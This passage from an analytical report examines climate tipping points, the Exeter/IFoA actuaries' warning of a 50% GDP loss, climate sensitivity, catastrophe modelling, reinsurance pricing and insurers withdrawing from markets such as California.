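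An estimate's size therefore does not indicate whether it includes tipping. All of the physical damage in the NGFS's 15% comes from familiar kinds of weather, so the cost of a tipping event would be additional. Emmerling and colleagues note that damage functions built from separate studies of different harms, such as the one in DICE-2023, can add an allowance for tipping. That allowance comes from models of events that nobody has observed.

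### A one-in-two chance by 2300

Tessa Moeller and colleagues estimated an almost one-in-two chance of triggering at least one major tipping element by 2300. They used a simple model in which the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon can affect one another. They ran it many times with different thresholds, timescales and links between elements, and with a range of temperatures for each emissions path.

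This figure comes from a scenario in which the world follows current policies this century, which would bring warming of 2.5–3 °C by 2100, and then cools to 1.5 °C by 2300. The cooling is a hopeful assumption, and the risk would be higher without it. The risk grows with every 0.1 °C of peak warming above 1.5 °C, and much faster above 2 °C. Policies in the next few decades can therefore change the risk considerably, even if most of the damage would come after 2100.

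The figure also depends on which elements the model includes. The model leaves out coral reefs, whose tipping at 1.5 °C is more than 99% likely according to the University of Exeter report. If it included them, triggering "at least one" element would be almost certain. A planner needs to know the chance for each element, because losing reefs and losing the West Antarctic ice sheet would harm different places at different times.

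The figure is also hard to convert into a yearly risk. A 50% chance over the 275 years to 2300 is equivalent to a constant chance of about 0.25% a year, half the 0.5% that defines an insurer's 1-in-200-year loss. But the insurer's 0.5% refers to losses within the year. If the Greenland ice sheet passed its threshold in 2060, this would lead to no insurance claims that year, and scientists might not know for decades that it had happened.

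### Do tipping points distract from nearer risks?

Schleussner and colleagues expect extreme weather and high warming to dominate economic tail risks until about mid-century. They also report growing criticism that climate risk assessments pay too much attention to tipping points. According to this criticism, focusing on remote catastrophes distracts from immediate dangers that scientists understand well and can project with confidence. Uncertainty about tipping can also give people an excuse for doing nothing or for extreme responses, and can make public debate more polarised.

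The criticism is less persuasive as a defence of the NGFS scenarios because they leave out nearer risks such as coastal flooding, winter storms and the rain from tropical cyclones. Adding sea-level rise would improve the scenarios whichever side is right, because it already affects coastal property and could later become much faster if an ice sheet tipped. Schleussner and colleagues recommend adding it as a first step.

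In November 2025, the NGFS also published a warning against basing policy on individual studies, using recent predictions of an AMOC collapse as an example. A few weeks later, *Nature* retracted the one study behind the NGFS's own damage estimates. The warning applies equally to ordinary climate damage and to tipping points.

Another difficulty is that the climate models behind the scenarios already simulate some weakening of the AMOC and the loss of Arctic sea ice, so adding the full effect of either would count part of it twice. Schleussner and colleagues suggest using storylines, singling out reefs and the Amazon, where serious economic losses could occur this century. The NGFS would need new models for this, and De Meulemeester reports that it plans to recruit scientists to help model risks from the loss of nature.

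### The short-term scenarios

In 2025 the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which do not use the retracted study and are more useful for decisions about the next few years. *ISDA* (2026), the consultancy iason's summary of work by the derivatives industry's trade association, gives their horizon as three to five years and discusses their use for assets that banks trade frequently. SDG News' *NGFS Launches Short-Term Climate Scenarios* describes how the scenarios combine climate policy, extreme weather and market reactions. Responsible Investor's *NGFS releases first short-term climate scenarios* notes that they also include compound events, in which several hazards occur together.

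Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, says these scenarios' treatment of climate damage leaves out the potential for catastrophe. It thinks they also understate the risk that governments dependent on oil revenue will default. Carbon Tracker also criticizes the energy models used for the long-term scenarios. Its Mike Coffin called it "very surprising" that oil prices rise in every scenario, even those in which demand falls fast enough to meet the Paris Agreement's goals.

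Over three to five years, physical losses from most tipping elements are likely to be small, so the NGFS can reasonably leave an ice-sheet collapse out of its short-term scenarios. Financial losses could come sooner if new measurements convinced investors that the AMOC had tipped, leading them to mark down northern European property and government bonds. A short-term scenario could include that fall in prices without assuming any physical damage.

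## The actuaries' warning of a 50% fall in GDP

Actuaries often have to set aside money for a risk before they have much data on it. They make a cautious assumption and revise it as claims come in. Since 2023, the University of Exeter and the British professional body for actuaries, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), have published four reports that apply this approach to climate change. Their best-known claim is that climate change could halve world GDP between 2070 and 2090. The later reports state that their views are the authors' own and not actuarial advice.

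The first report, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), looked at what large British investors had disclosed about climate risk. One investor estimated that a "hot house" world with at least 3 °C of warming would lower its yearly returns by 0.1%, compared with 0.2% for an orderly switch to clean energy. Trust and colleagues blamed such results partly on damage functions that leave out tipping points. The second report, *Climate Scorpion* (March 2024), urged governments to assess the "risk of ruin", which the University of Exeter's *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate 'ruin'* defines as the point past which global society can no longer adapt.

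### Planetary solvency

An insurance regulator first decides how likely a failure it will tolerate, then checks whether each insurer has enough capital to meet that standard. In *Planetary Solvency*, Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025) want governments to manage climate risk in the same way. The first step would be to set limits, with a very low tolerance for warming above 1.5 °C, the crossing of tipping points, the breakdown of ecosystems, and mass displacement or death. An independent body would then report each year on whether the world was on course to stay within those limits.

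In DICE, by contrast, the optimal policy can involve passing a dangerous threshold if staying below it costs too much. Under planetary solvency, the tolerable chance of disaster is an explicit political choice. Trust and colleagues point out that widely used carbon budgets give at best a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, while European insurers must keep their chance of failure to no more than 0.5%.

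That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 0.5% applies to a single year and would compound to about 31% over 75 years. Missing 1.5 °C is also much less serious than insolvency.

The 2025 report came with a scale for rating risks, which Lenton and Saye (2025) set out in their slides. The scale's "Extreme" row lists 3 °C of warming by 2050, a 50% loss of GDP and more than 4 billion deaths. These are separate measures of severity, and the authors did not calculate that one would cause the others. They rated the climate impacts of 2025 one level higher than the economic impacts. The Guardian nevertheless reported that 3 °C by 2050 could bring more than 4 billion deaths.

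The slides also call warming of 3 °C by 2050 "possible", which the scale defines as a 40–60% chance. Reaching 3 °C by then from today's 1.37 °C would take about 0.65 °C of warming a decade, more than twice the current rate. A year later, the fourth report described 3 °C by 2050 as a low-probability scenario.

### How the actuaries got 50%

The figure comes from a method the economist Steve Keen developed, which works backwards from economic collapse, as a reverse stress test does. Trust, Joshi and colleagues chose a temperature at which the economy would stop functioning, trying 4, 5 and 6 °C, and drew an S-shaped curve of losses up to that point. They then assumed that the world would warm by 0.3 °C a decade and used the curve to estimate when half of output would be lost.

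The curve is a logistic function,

D = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − m)))

where D is the share of output lost, T is warming, m is the warming at which half of output is lost, and k sets how steeply losses rise. The table uses a simplified reconstruction in which the loss is 1% at 1.2 °C, the level of warming in 2023, and 99% at the chosen temperature of ruin. Because the curve is symmetrical, half of output is gone midway between the two.

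| Chosen temperature of ruin | Loss at 3 °C | Warming at which half of output is lost | Year, at 0.3 °C a decade | Year, at 0.2 °C a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 79% | 2.6 °C | 2070 | 2093 |
| 5 °C | 44% | 3.1 °C | 2086 | 2118 |
| 6 °C | 24% | 3.6 °C | 2103 | 2143 |

At 3 °C of warming, the original curve that assumes ruin at 4 °C gives a loss of about 80%, and the one that assumes ruin at 6 °C gives about 30%, so the reconstruction is close. DICE-2023 gives a loss of 3.1% at the same temperature.

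The 50% is therefore a judgement about the point at which society would fail, not a forecast. The curve and the warming rate turn that judgement into a date, and nobody fitted the upper part of the curve to data. Trust, Joshi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the method does not model individual risks, and gave the dates as 2070–2090 "depending on how you parameterise the distribution".

The 2025 report quoted the dates without those words, although it did warn that all such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The Guardian called a 50% fall in GDP a plausible worst case. The fourth report, *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026), stated that "our economic analysis shows" it could happen later this century, and explained the method ten pages later.

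### Half of what?

A 50% loss of GDP normally means that output is half of what it would have been without climate change. In the NGFS baseline, world output reaches roughly $460 trillion in 2080. Half of that is $230 trillion, about twice the 2015 level, so the world could still be richer than it is today after a 50% loss in this sense.

Timothy Lenton, a co-author of the 2023 and 2025 reports, described the figure as "a fifty-fifty chance of losing everything or having a major social collapse", rather than a certain loss of half, in an interview with Doering (2025), *An Economist’s Dire Forecast About Just How Much Climate Change Will Impact GDP*. The gamble is much worse than the certain loss. Under the utility function U = √C, which assumes mild risk aversion, a coin toss between normal consumption and none is as bad as a certain loss of 75%. A pension fund could plan to pay smaller pensions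 from a smaller economy, but it has no way to prepare for the loss of the whole economy.

*Parasol Lost* adds to the confusion by claiming that damage would overwhelm economic growth of 3% a year at between 1.5 and 2 °C. Its curves do pass a 3% loss in that range, but this means that output is 3% lower than it would have been without the damage, which puts the economy only about a year behind. In the reconstruction with ruin at 5 °C, output keeps growing until warming reaches about 3 °C, around 2080. Growth would stop much earlier only if the damage were subtracted from each year's growth rate.

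### The case for starting with the worst estimate

Trust and colleagues defend their estimate mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Some policymakers still cite an estimate of a 2% loss at 3 °C, which assumes that climate change would barely affect 87% of the economy. Trust and colleagues compare such work to a risk assessment for the Titanic that leaves out the possibility of sinking. They think a prudent planner should adopt the highest estimate and lower it only when evidence shows it is too high. Lenton says he would rather not use GDP, but does so because policymakers understand it.

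They are right that a model without tipping points can't show that tipping is harmless, but such a model is not evidence that collapse is likely either. Most economists who have tried to include more kinds of damage get much lower figures than 50%. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* builds its estimates from physical models of separate impacts and finds a loss of 10–12% of GDP at 3 °C in 2100. Even that loss was enough to justify limiting warming to less than 2 °C. The estimates leave out some impacts, so the true figure could be higher.

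Past data cannot show whether damage will follow an S-curve, because an S-curve is almost flat at first. In the reconstruction with ruin at 5 °C, damage rises only from 1% to 1.6% of output as warming increases from 1.2 to 1.4 °C.

Starting with the highest estimate also makes it more likely that errors have inflated the starting figure. Faulty data for Uzbekistan inflated one of the highest estimates in 2024, which came from the study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz. Insurers have a better way to be cautious. European rules require them to calculate a best estimate of future claims and then add a separate margin for risk. The 50% figure combines the estimate and the margin, so readers can't see how much of it is caution.

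### What cleaner air may reveal

*Parasol Lost* argues that the world may also warm faster than expected. Sulphur pollution from coal and oil forms tiny particles, or aerosols, that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. The report puts their cooling effect at about 0.5 °C. Aerosols wash out of the air within weeks, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. So when countries clean up their air, some of the warming that pollution had hidden appears quickly.

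The report's larger claim concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A simple energy budget shows the connection:

S = 3.9 × T / (G − A − N)

S is the sensitivity and T is the warming so far. G is the heating from greenhouse gases, A is the cooling from aerosols, and N is the energy imbalance, the heat that the planet is still taking up, mostly into the ocean. G, A and N are in watts per square metre, and 3.9 is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. With round numbers close to today's (T = 1.4, G = 4.0, A = 1.1 and N = 1.0), the sensitivity is 2.9 °C. If aerosols cool more strongly, so that A is 1.5, the sensitivity rises to 3.6 °C, because less net heating would have caused the same warming and the climate must therefore respond more strongly to each unit of heating.

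*Parasol Lost* offers three kinds of evidence. Satellite measurements show that Earth's energy imbalance has doubled in recent decades. Most climate models did not reproduce this increase, and models with low sensitivity did not predict it. Some studies of ancient climates also point to high sensitivity. Warming has sped up from about 0.18 °C a decade to 0.27 °C, or as much as 0.4 °C in some analyses that remove natural variability.

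The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3 °C, with a 90% chance that it lies between 2 and 5 °C. *Parasol Lost* suggests a value close to 4 °C or above. James Hansen and colleagues argue for a similarly high value, while a large 2020 assessment led by Steven Sherwood gave a 90% range of 2.3–4.7 °C. Both ranges include 4 °C, and few climate scientists would rule it out.

The satellite record is short, and what it shows has several possible explanations. Fewer aerosols or clouds that thin as the world warms could point to high sensitivity, but a natural swing in cloud cover would not. *Parasol Lost* acknowledges that the recent acceleration may be partly temporary. Its foreword describes a risk that sensitivity is near the top of the range, but its final section refers to "strong evidence" that it is. The foreword's wording fits the evidence better.

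The report's forecast that warming will probably pass 2 °C before 2050 does not depend on this dispute. At 0.27 °C a decade, warming would rise from 1.37 °C in 2025 to 2 °C in about 2048. At the older rate of 0.18 °C, it would reach that level around 2060.

The authors propose a "recovery plan" like those that regulators have required of banks and insurers since the 2008 financial crisis. Its quickest measure is to cut methane, which warms the planet over 80 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide in its first 20 years. Cutting methane would help offset the warming from cleaner air and makes sense whether climate sensitivity is 3 or 4 °C. The plan also includes halting deforestation and researching technologies that could reduce the energy imbalance directly.

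### Lower emissions, higher sensitivity

Estimates of sensitivity may be rising, but expectations for emissions have fallen. For years, researchers used the RCP8.5 pathway as their worst case, and often as business as usual. It is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100, and it assumes that the world burns several times as much coal as today. In 2023, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* described the world as in line with RCP8.5. But emissions pathways differ little in their first decades, so a match so far is weak evidence about emissions in 2100.

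Cheap renewable energy and climate policy have since made that much coal burning very hard to imagine, and the modellers Barlow mentioned no longer consider it plausible this century. In a survey that the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability describes, climate experts' expectations were consistent with current policies succeeding and becoming stronger.

The table shows IPCC figures, as *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* reproduces them. The bottom row is SSP5-8.5, the updated version of RCP8.5.

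| Emissions | Median warming in 2100 | Chance of exceeding 2 °C | Chance of exceeding 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 °C | 24% | 1% |
| Intermediate | 2.7 °C | 92% | 29% |
| High | 3.5 °C | 100% | 78% |
| Very high | 4.2 °C | 100% | 96% |

Dropping the bottom row makes warming of 4–5 °C this century much less likely but leaves a substantial risk of 3 °C. Even with intermediate emissions, the chance of reaching 3 °C is 29%, and higher sensitivity would increase it. If sensitivity were 4 °C instead of 3 °C and warming rose in proportion, the intermediate pathway would reach 3.6 °C, slightly more than the high pathway reaches at a sensitivity of 3 °C. The true increase by 2100 would be smaller, because about a third of the eventual warming takes more than a century to appear.

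The claim of a 50% loss never depended on RCP8.5. Warming of 0.3 °C a decade leads to about 3.5 °C in 2100, the median for high emissions. With intermediate emissions and a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, the reconstruction that assumes ruin at 5 °C gives a loss of 28% in 2100. A planner who keeps a 50% loss as a scenario for this century now has to assume high emissions, high sensitivity or an economy that fails at a lower temperature.

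### What 68 climate scientists said

In February 2026, the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, which seemed to support the actuaries. Its lead author, Jesse Abrams, had also co-written *Planetary Solvency* and *Parasol Lost*. His team collected the judgements of 68 climate scientists through a structured process called expert elicitation. Carbon Tracker says the scientists came from 12 countries.

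The scientists strongly agreed that current damage functions underestimate the risk. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of the report, describes their objection to measuring harm by global average temperature. People and businesses suffer from local extremes, which an average conceals. The Texas winter storm of 2021 caused more than $195 billion of damage but hardly affected the global average. The report also criticises GDP as a measure, because it leaves out deaths and damaged ecosystems and can rise after a disaster as people rebuild.

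The objection to using average temperature is weaker for heatwaves and downpours, which intensify as the average rises, than for an AMOC collapse, which would cool Europe in a warmer world.

The report recommends that the NGFS show a range of damage, such as 44–88% of GDP at 3 °C. To build this range, Abrams and colleagues calibrated damage separately at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 °C, added temperatures beyond which the economy collapses, and combined several curve shapes, weighting each by how probable they thought it was. They could not determine the right shape from historical disaster losses, because the fitted curves explained less than 10% of the variation.

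The range, like the actuaries' 50%, therefore depends heavily on the temperature at which collapse begins. In the simplified reconstruction, lowering the temperature of ruin from 5 °C to 3.7 °C raises the loss at 3 °C from 44% to 88%. The two results also share authors and a method of reasoning, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Can climate scientists estimate economic losses?

Abrams told the Guardian that some economic models estimate a 10% loss at 3–4 °C of warming, while climate scientists expect the economy and society to "cease to function as we know it" (Common Dreams, 2026). Climate scientists know far more than economists about what 3 °C would do to rainfall, heat and ice, but estimating the loss of GDP also requires knowing how people would respond.

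The effect of a food shock on GDP depends heavily on how people and governments respond. Farming makes up about 4% of world GDP, and Lenton says an AMOC collapse could halve the area suitable for wheat and maize. Halving farm output would reduce GDP by 2–3% if people could easily replace the lost output with other goods, but by 50% if every other activity needed food in fixed proportion. The actual loss would lie between these extremes, depending on stocks, trade, diets and whether governments ban exports. Neither climate science nor economic data from years when the world had enough to eat can establish its size.

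Earlier surveys produced much lower estimates for 3 °C, averaging 13% among the natural scientists Nordhaus surveyed and about 10% among the economists Howard and Sylvan surveyed. Answers depend partly on how researchers ask the questions. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) warns that experts have little practice expressing their beliefs as probabilities and are prone to systematic bias. Researchers can partly correct for this by including questions with known answers and giving more weight to the experts who do well on them.

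The case for cutting emissions does not depend on the higher range. In 2021, the Institute for Policy Integrity surveyed 738 economists, about a third of those it invited, and they widely agreed that reaching net zero by mid-century would probably be worth the cost. The range matters more to a bank or insurer deciding how much capital to hold, but 44–88% is too uncertain to replace a central estimate for that purpose. According to Net Zero Investor's *Toolkit is broken*, Riccardo Rebonato of the EDHEC Climate Institute instead models losses as a full probability distribution, to which he can add tipping points, although he still has to choose their probabilities.

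Climate scientists outside the Exeter group, including Rowan Sutton and Peter Stott, also call for a global assessment of the risks. Their *Global call to action* (2026), published by the Met Office, says no authoritative, up-to-date one exists. For such an assessment, climate scientists could estimate how likely several major harvests are to fail together, and economists could estimate how far trade and food stocks could limit the damage.

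## How insurers price, reinsure and withdraw

Property insurers mostly don't need to know whether 3 °C of warming would cost 3% or 50% of GDP, because they can raise their prices or leave a market each year. This protects them well against slow changes such as rising seas, but less well against a sudden change that their models omit. In either case, much of the loss falls on people who cannot leave as easily.

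### From a simulated flood to a premium

A catastrophe model combines hazard, vulnerability, exposure and policy terms. The hazard is a catalogue of simulated disasters, with a map of the wind speed or water depth in each. Vulnerability is the share of a building's value that a given wind speed or water depth destroys, which depends on features such as the roof's age. Exposure is the list of insured buildings, with their locations and rebuilding costs. The policy terms include the excess (the part of a claim the owner pays) and the maximum payout.

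In one simulated flood, half a metre of water destroys 20% of the value of a house that would cost £300,000 to rebuild, causing a £60,000 loss. With an excess of £1,000, the insurer pays £59,000. The software repeats this for every house and every disaster, then adds up the claims in each simulated year. Verisk (2026), a company that sells such models, uses a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years. If an insurer sorts those years from highest claims to lowest, the total for the 500th is its 1-in-200-year loss, and the average across all the years is its expected yearly loss.

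Repairs also cost more after a large disaster because many property owners need builders at once. Verisk estimates that this adds 10% to the world's average yearly insured loss and could add 23% to the cost of a 1-in-100-year tropical cyclone in the United States.

A hypothetical insurer covers 100,000 homes, with an expected yearly loss of £20 million and a 1-in-200-year loss of £400 million. It buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover the part of its yearly losses between £50 million and £300 million. In a £400 million year the reinsurer pays £250 million, so the insurer needs £150 million of its own capital.

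| What the premiums have to cover | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Expected claims that the insurer pays itself | 11 |
| Reinsurance (£9 million of expected claims, £9 million for the reinsurer's capital) | 18 |
| Expenses | 10 |
| A 10% return on the insurer's £150 million of capital | 15 |
| Total, or £540 a home | 54 |

Expected claims make up only £20 million of the total. Another £24 million pays investors in the two companies for bearing the risk of a very bad year, so premiums can rise sharply when the worst years get worse, even if average claims hardly change.

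### A hundred thousand versions of the present

Verisk's 100,000 simulated years are all versions of roughly the present year, with different weather. They include disasters worse than any on record, and Verisk adjusts them for the warming that has already happened, but every one of them has today's ocean currents and ice sheets.

Verisk's model of American hurricanes depends on how warm one part of the ocean is relative to the others. An AMOC collapse would cool the North Atlantic while the tropics stayed warm. Simulating more years with today's currents would never produce that pattern. To include a collapse, an insurer would need a second catalogue of simulated years for a different climate and a yearly probability of switching to it.

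The second catalogue would make almost no difference to next year's capital. If there is a 0.1% chance that the climate switches, and the switch would make a £400 million loss four times as likely, the chance of that loss next year rises from 0.5% to 0.5015%. Leaving out the second catalogue becomes serious if the switch has already happened unnoticed, or for anyone with a 25-year commitment.

Estimates of today's risk are also less settled than the long catalogue suggests. Verisk's estimate of the average yearly insured loss worldwide rose from $87 billion in 2021 to $171 billion in 2026. The value of insured property grew by about 7% a year, which alone would have raised the estimate to only about $122 billion. Most of the rest of the increase came from new models, wider coverage and revised views of the hazard. Models of wildfires and thunderstorms are less mature than those of hurricanes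 and earthquakes, according to Swiss Re's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026), a yearly review by one of the largest reinsurers. People start about 85% of American wildfires, so new housing near a forest adds both fuel and ways for a fire to start. Modellers have struggled to capture this interaction.

Projections of gradual warming can also make tail risks seem less worrying. Fathom, a flood-modelling company owned by Swiss Re, expects changes in flood hazard to raise average American flood losses by 29% by 2050 under medium emissions. It expects the 1-in-250-year loss to grow about a third more slowly than the average, because most of the increase comes from frequent, moderate floods. These projections are for a climate that changes smoothly, and Fathom's uncertainty range leaves out anything the underlying climate models miss.

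### When 1 in 200 becomes 1 in 50

If the climate does shift, and a 1-in-200-year loss becomes a 1-in-50-year loss, the chance of suffering it at least once changes as follows.

| Period | Old odds | New odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10 years | 5% | 18% |
| 25 years (a typical mortgage) | 12% | 40% |

The insurer might not learn from its own claims that its yearly chance of a loss large enough to exhaust its capital has risen from 0.5% to 2%. Even at 2%, it has a 67% chance of getting through 20 years without such a loss, compared with 90% at 0.5%, so 20 years without one is only weak evidence that the risk hasn't changed.

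An insurer faces a large cost once it learns that big losses have become more likely. If every big loss is now four times as likely, the old 1-in-800-year loss, say £700 million, is the new 1-in-200-year loss. With the same reinsurance, the insurer needs £450 million of capital instead of £150 million. The return on the extra £300 million adds £30 million a year to its costs, or £300 a home, before any extra claims.

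### Leaving before the loss arrives

Slow change is much easier for the insurer. If a home's expected yearly loss starts at £500 and grows by 5% a year, it reaches about £1,600 in the 25th year. That growth adds about £11,400 to the expected cost of insuring the home over the 25 years. An insurer that had guaranteed the starting price for the whole period would bear all of it. One that reprices every year, but a year late, bears about £1,100, and the homeowner pays the other £10,300.

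Anthony Hobley, until recently a senior climate specialist at the insurance broker Howden, thinks annual policies waste the industry's knowledge. "Our pricing skill is only ever deployed twelve months at a time," he wrote in a post quoted in *Europe's Insurers Cut Coverage of Weather Losses, Report Says* (Rudgard and Naik, 2026). A buyer would learn much more about a house from a 25-year policy than from a one-year policy. But the insurer would have to hold capital against 25 years of uncertain change, and the premium could be more than most buyers would pay.

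Repricing can also fail if a regulator refuses the increase or a competitor with a more optimistic model keeps its prices low. Laybourn and Cox (2026), in *Insurance is stuck in the delayed disclosure trap*, argue that competition also discourages insurers from disclosing how bad their projections are, because a firm that does so may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet. Each firm therefore has a reason to say nothing and plan to leave the market in time. But they cannot all leave first, and a sudden climate shift could cause the losses before any of them leaves.

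### Bad years that coincide

Reinsurers can offer cover more cheaply than a local insurer could provide it for itself because disasters in different places rarely coincide. If a reinsurer covers n regions, and the yearly loss in each has standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between any two regions. With ten regions and a σ of £100 million, the total varies by £316 million if the regions are independent, £608 million if the correlation is 0.3, and £1 billion if they all have their bad years together. The average loss is the same in all three cases.

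The industry relies on different regions having their worst years at different times. Verisk estimates the 1-in-100-year insured loss at $433 billion in North America, $101 billion in Europe, $67 billion in Latin America, $58 billion in Asia and $35 billion in Oceania. These add up to $694 billion, but the 1-in-100-year loss for the whole world is $477 billion. If the regions' worst years always coincided, a reinsurer covering all of them would need about 45% more capital.

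For the insurer of 100,000 homes, the reinsurer's charge for capital would then rise from £9 million to about £13 million, raising the price of reinsurance from £18 million to £22 million. The insurer's customers would pay more even though the risk to their own homes had not changed.

Some links between regions currently help reinsurers. El Niño suppresses hurricanes in the North Atlantic and strengthens tropical cyclones in the North Pacific, as Munich Re's *Lower losses, growing risks* (2026) explains, so losses in the two regions partly offset each other. An AMOC collapse could instead increase losses in two regions at once, by bringing more winter storms to Europe and higher water to the American east coast in the same years. Nobody has estimated the resulting correlations, so reinsurers cannot yet price them.

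### What disasters cost in 2025 and 2026

Swiss Re and Munich Re, the two largest reinsurers, each publish estimates of the world's losses from natural disasters. Munich Re's 2025 figures come from a company release that the German website Sonnenseite reproduced. Swiss Re's 2026 figures come from its *First-half 2026 insured natural catastrophe losses* (2026).

| Period | Source | Total loss, $ billion | Insured | Uninsured |
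|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Swiss Re | 220 | 107 | 113 |
| 2025 | Munich Re | 224 | 108 | 116 |
| January–June 2026 | Swiss Re | 100 | 42 | 58 |
| January–June 2026 | Munich Re | 112 | 44 | 68 |

The two firms' figures for 2026 differ mainly because Munich Re puts the damage from June's earthquakes in Venezuela at $30 billion and Swiss Re puts it at about $20 billion. Earthquakes are unrelated to climate, and almost none of the Venezuelan damage was insured.

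Both periods were quiet by recent standards. No hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, for the first time in ten years. Insured losses in the first half of 2026 were less than half the $95 billion of a year earlier, according to Munich Re's *Natural disasters in the first half of 2026* (2026). But most years fall below the trend, and a few lie far above it. Swiss Re puts the trend for 2026 at $148 billion and estimates a one-in-ten chance of losses of about $320 billion.

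Insured losses have grown by 5–7% a year after inflation. Swiss Re attributes most of the growth in weather losses since 1970, which it estimates at 6.1% a year, to factors other than climate change. Rising wealth accounts for 3.6 percentage points, population growth for 1.0, wider insurance cover for 0.8 and construction costs for 0.4. The remaining 0.2 points (range −0.6 to 0.6) cover everything else, including climate change.

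The remainder can be near zero even when a hazard has worsened, because better protection may have offset the change. Swiss Re cites research finding that adaptation has cut European flood losses by about 63% since 1950. The remainder is large for some hazards. Insured wildfire losses in North America have grown by about 14% a year, and exposure and insurance explain only about 40% of that growth. Thunderstorm losses in Europe have grown by 10% a year, and more than half of that growth is unexplained.

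Even those remainders include effects other than climate. The wildfire figure also reflects the rapid spread of housing into the most fire-prone areas, and the European figure reflects the use of rooftop solar panels, which hail breaks easily. Carbon Brief's *How wildfires and storms drove insurance losses in 2025 in three charts* (2026) notes that Swiss Re's review does not explicitly discuss the role of climate change in the year's losses, although the previous edition mentioned climate change at least six times.

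These records contain very little information about tipping, and Swiss Re itself warns that an analysis of past losses under-represents the tail. The records also omit much of the harm from present-day warming. By Swiss Re's preliminary estimate, the June 2026 heatwave killed more than 20,000 people in Europe, but property insurers paid little because heat rarely damages buildings.

### Los Angeles and the insurer of last resort

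In January 2025, winds of nearly 160 km/h drove the Palisades and Eaton fires into dense neighbourhoods of Los Angeles County, where the fires destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. Allianz (2026) puts the economic loss at $65 billion, of which insurers covered about $40 billion. Households, businesses and public agencies bore the remaining loss of roughly $25 billion.

Large reinsurers paid surprisingly little of the rest. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* (2026) estimates that 20 major reinsurers bore about 22% of the insured loss, or roughly $9 billion. Since 2023, reinsurers have required insurers to bear more of each loss before reinsurance pays. They have kept this requirement even as competition has pushed their prices down.

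Many insurers had already been leaving California. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped selling new home policies there in 2023 and announced in 2024 that it would not renew about 30,000 existing ones. Climate was only part of the reason. California must approve home insurance prices, and until the end of 2024 it required insurers to base their wildfire charges on past losses rather than catastrophe models. An insurer that thought the risk had risen above the historical average could not charge for the difference, so it had good reason to leave. Verisk reports that the state now allows the models, which should bring some insurers back at higher prices.

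Homeowners who could not find cover elsewhere turned to the FAIR Plan, a pool that sells basic fire cover and that all the state's property insurers must support. By September 2024 it had about 450,000 residential policies, more than twice as many as four years earlier.

The fires cost the FAIR Plan about $4 billion, more than it could pay from its own funds and reinsurance. In February 2025 it collected $1 billion from its member insurers, who could recover up to half of that from their own customers. A homeowner in San Francisco with a different insurer could therefore help pay for a house in Los Angeles. An insurer that leaves a neighbourhood but stays in the state also keeps part of the risk, because it can be charged for the plan's losses there.

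Higher insurance costs affect lenders even where no homes burn. If a borrower's policy lapses, the lender buys one and adds the cost to the borrower's bill. For a household that pays $2,500 a month on its mortgage and $200 for insurance, a rise in the monthly premium to $700 increases the total by 19%. Some households will fall behind on their payments, and others will sell at a price that reflects the new premium.

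Part of this risk then passes to taxpayers. Large insurers have also withdrawn from Florida, and Parinitha Sastry, Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found in 2023 that smaller, financially weaker insurers took their place. Lenders responded by selling more of the mortgages on homes insured by these companies to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the federal government controls. If one of these insurers failed, the government could therefore lose money without any loss to the original lender.

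### A warning from inside the industry

On 14 October 2026, a group of senior insurance professionals in Britain and the rest of Europe anonymously published a memo, *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), through Inside Track, a British non-profit. According to the memo, the industry plans to respond to climate change by first raising prices, then excluding hazards such as wildfire from its policies, and finally withdrawing from some places and industries altogether. The memo says this has begun and will accelerate, with the heaviest effects on farms and on coastal, mountain and flood-prone communities.

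They also allege that some firms ask their modellers to give projections a "haircut" to avoid causing alarm and to keep deals going. Some insurers use outdated models, and the industry relies on a small number of models. According to the memo, the models show that current emissions would cause "catastrophic damage" to many of today's customers, even before considering tipping points.

Rudgard and Naik report that the memo draws on about two dozen people. The Association of British Insurers replied that the industry invests significantly in understanding its risks, and that resilience also needs action from government and the rest of society. Some executives have made points similar to the memo's under their own names. Amanda Blanc, who runs the insurer Aviva, has warned that flood risk already threatens to make some new British homes uninsurable. Sellers (2026) reports in *Insurers pressed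 to “manage down” climate numbers, insiders warn* that insurers in the United States have declined to renew more than two million policies.

The memo is good evidence about the industry's incentives, since anyone can see that yearly contracts make repricing and withdrawal easy. It is weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because it gives no figures from the models it describes and outsiders cannot check how common the alleged haircuts are. The memo says that the pressure exists in some firms but not all.

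### How far the comparison with 2008 holds

The authors claim that a large increase in uninsured homes could undermine the mortgage market and lead to a crisis like that of 2008. At first sight, the industry's finances seem to be evidence against this. S&P Global Ratings expects the 20 reinsurers to make about $51 billion before tax in 2026, after setting aside about $21.5 billion for natural catastrophes. They could therefore absorb about $73 billion in disaster losses before their capital fell.

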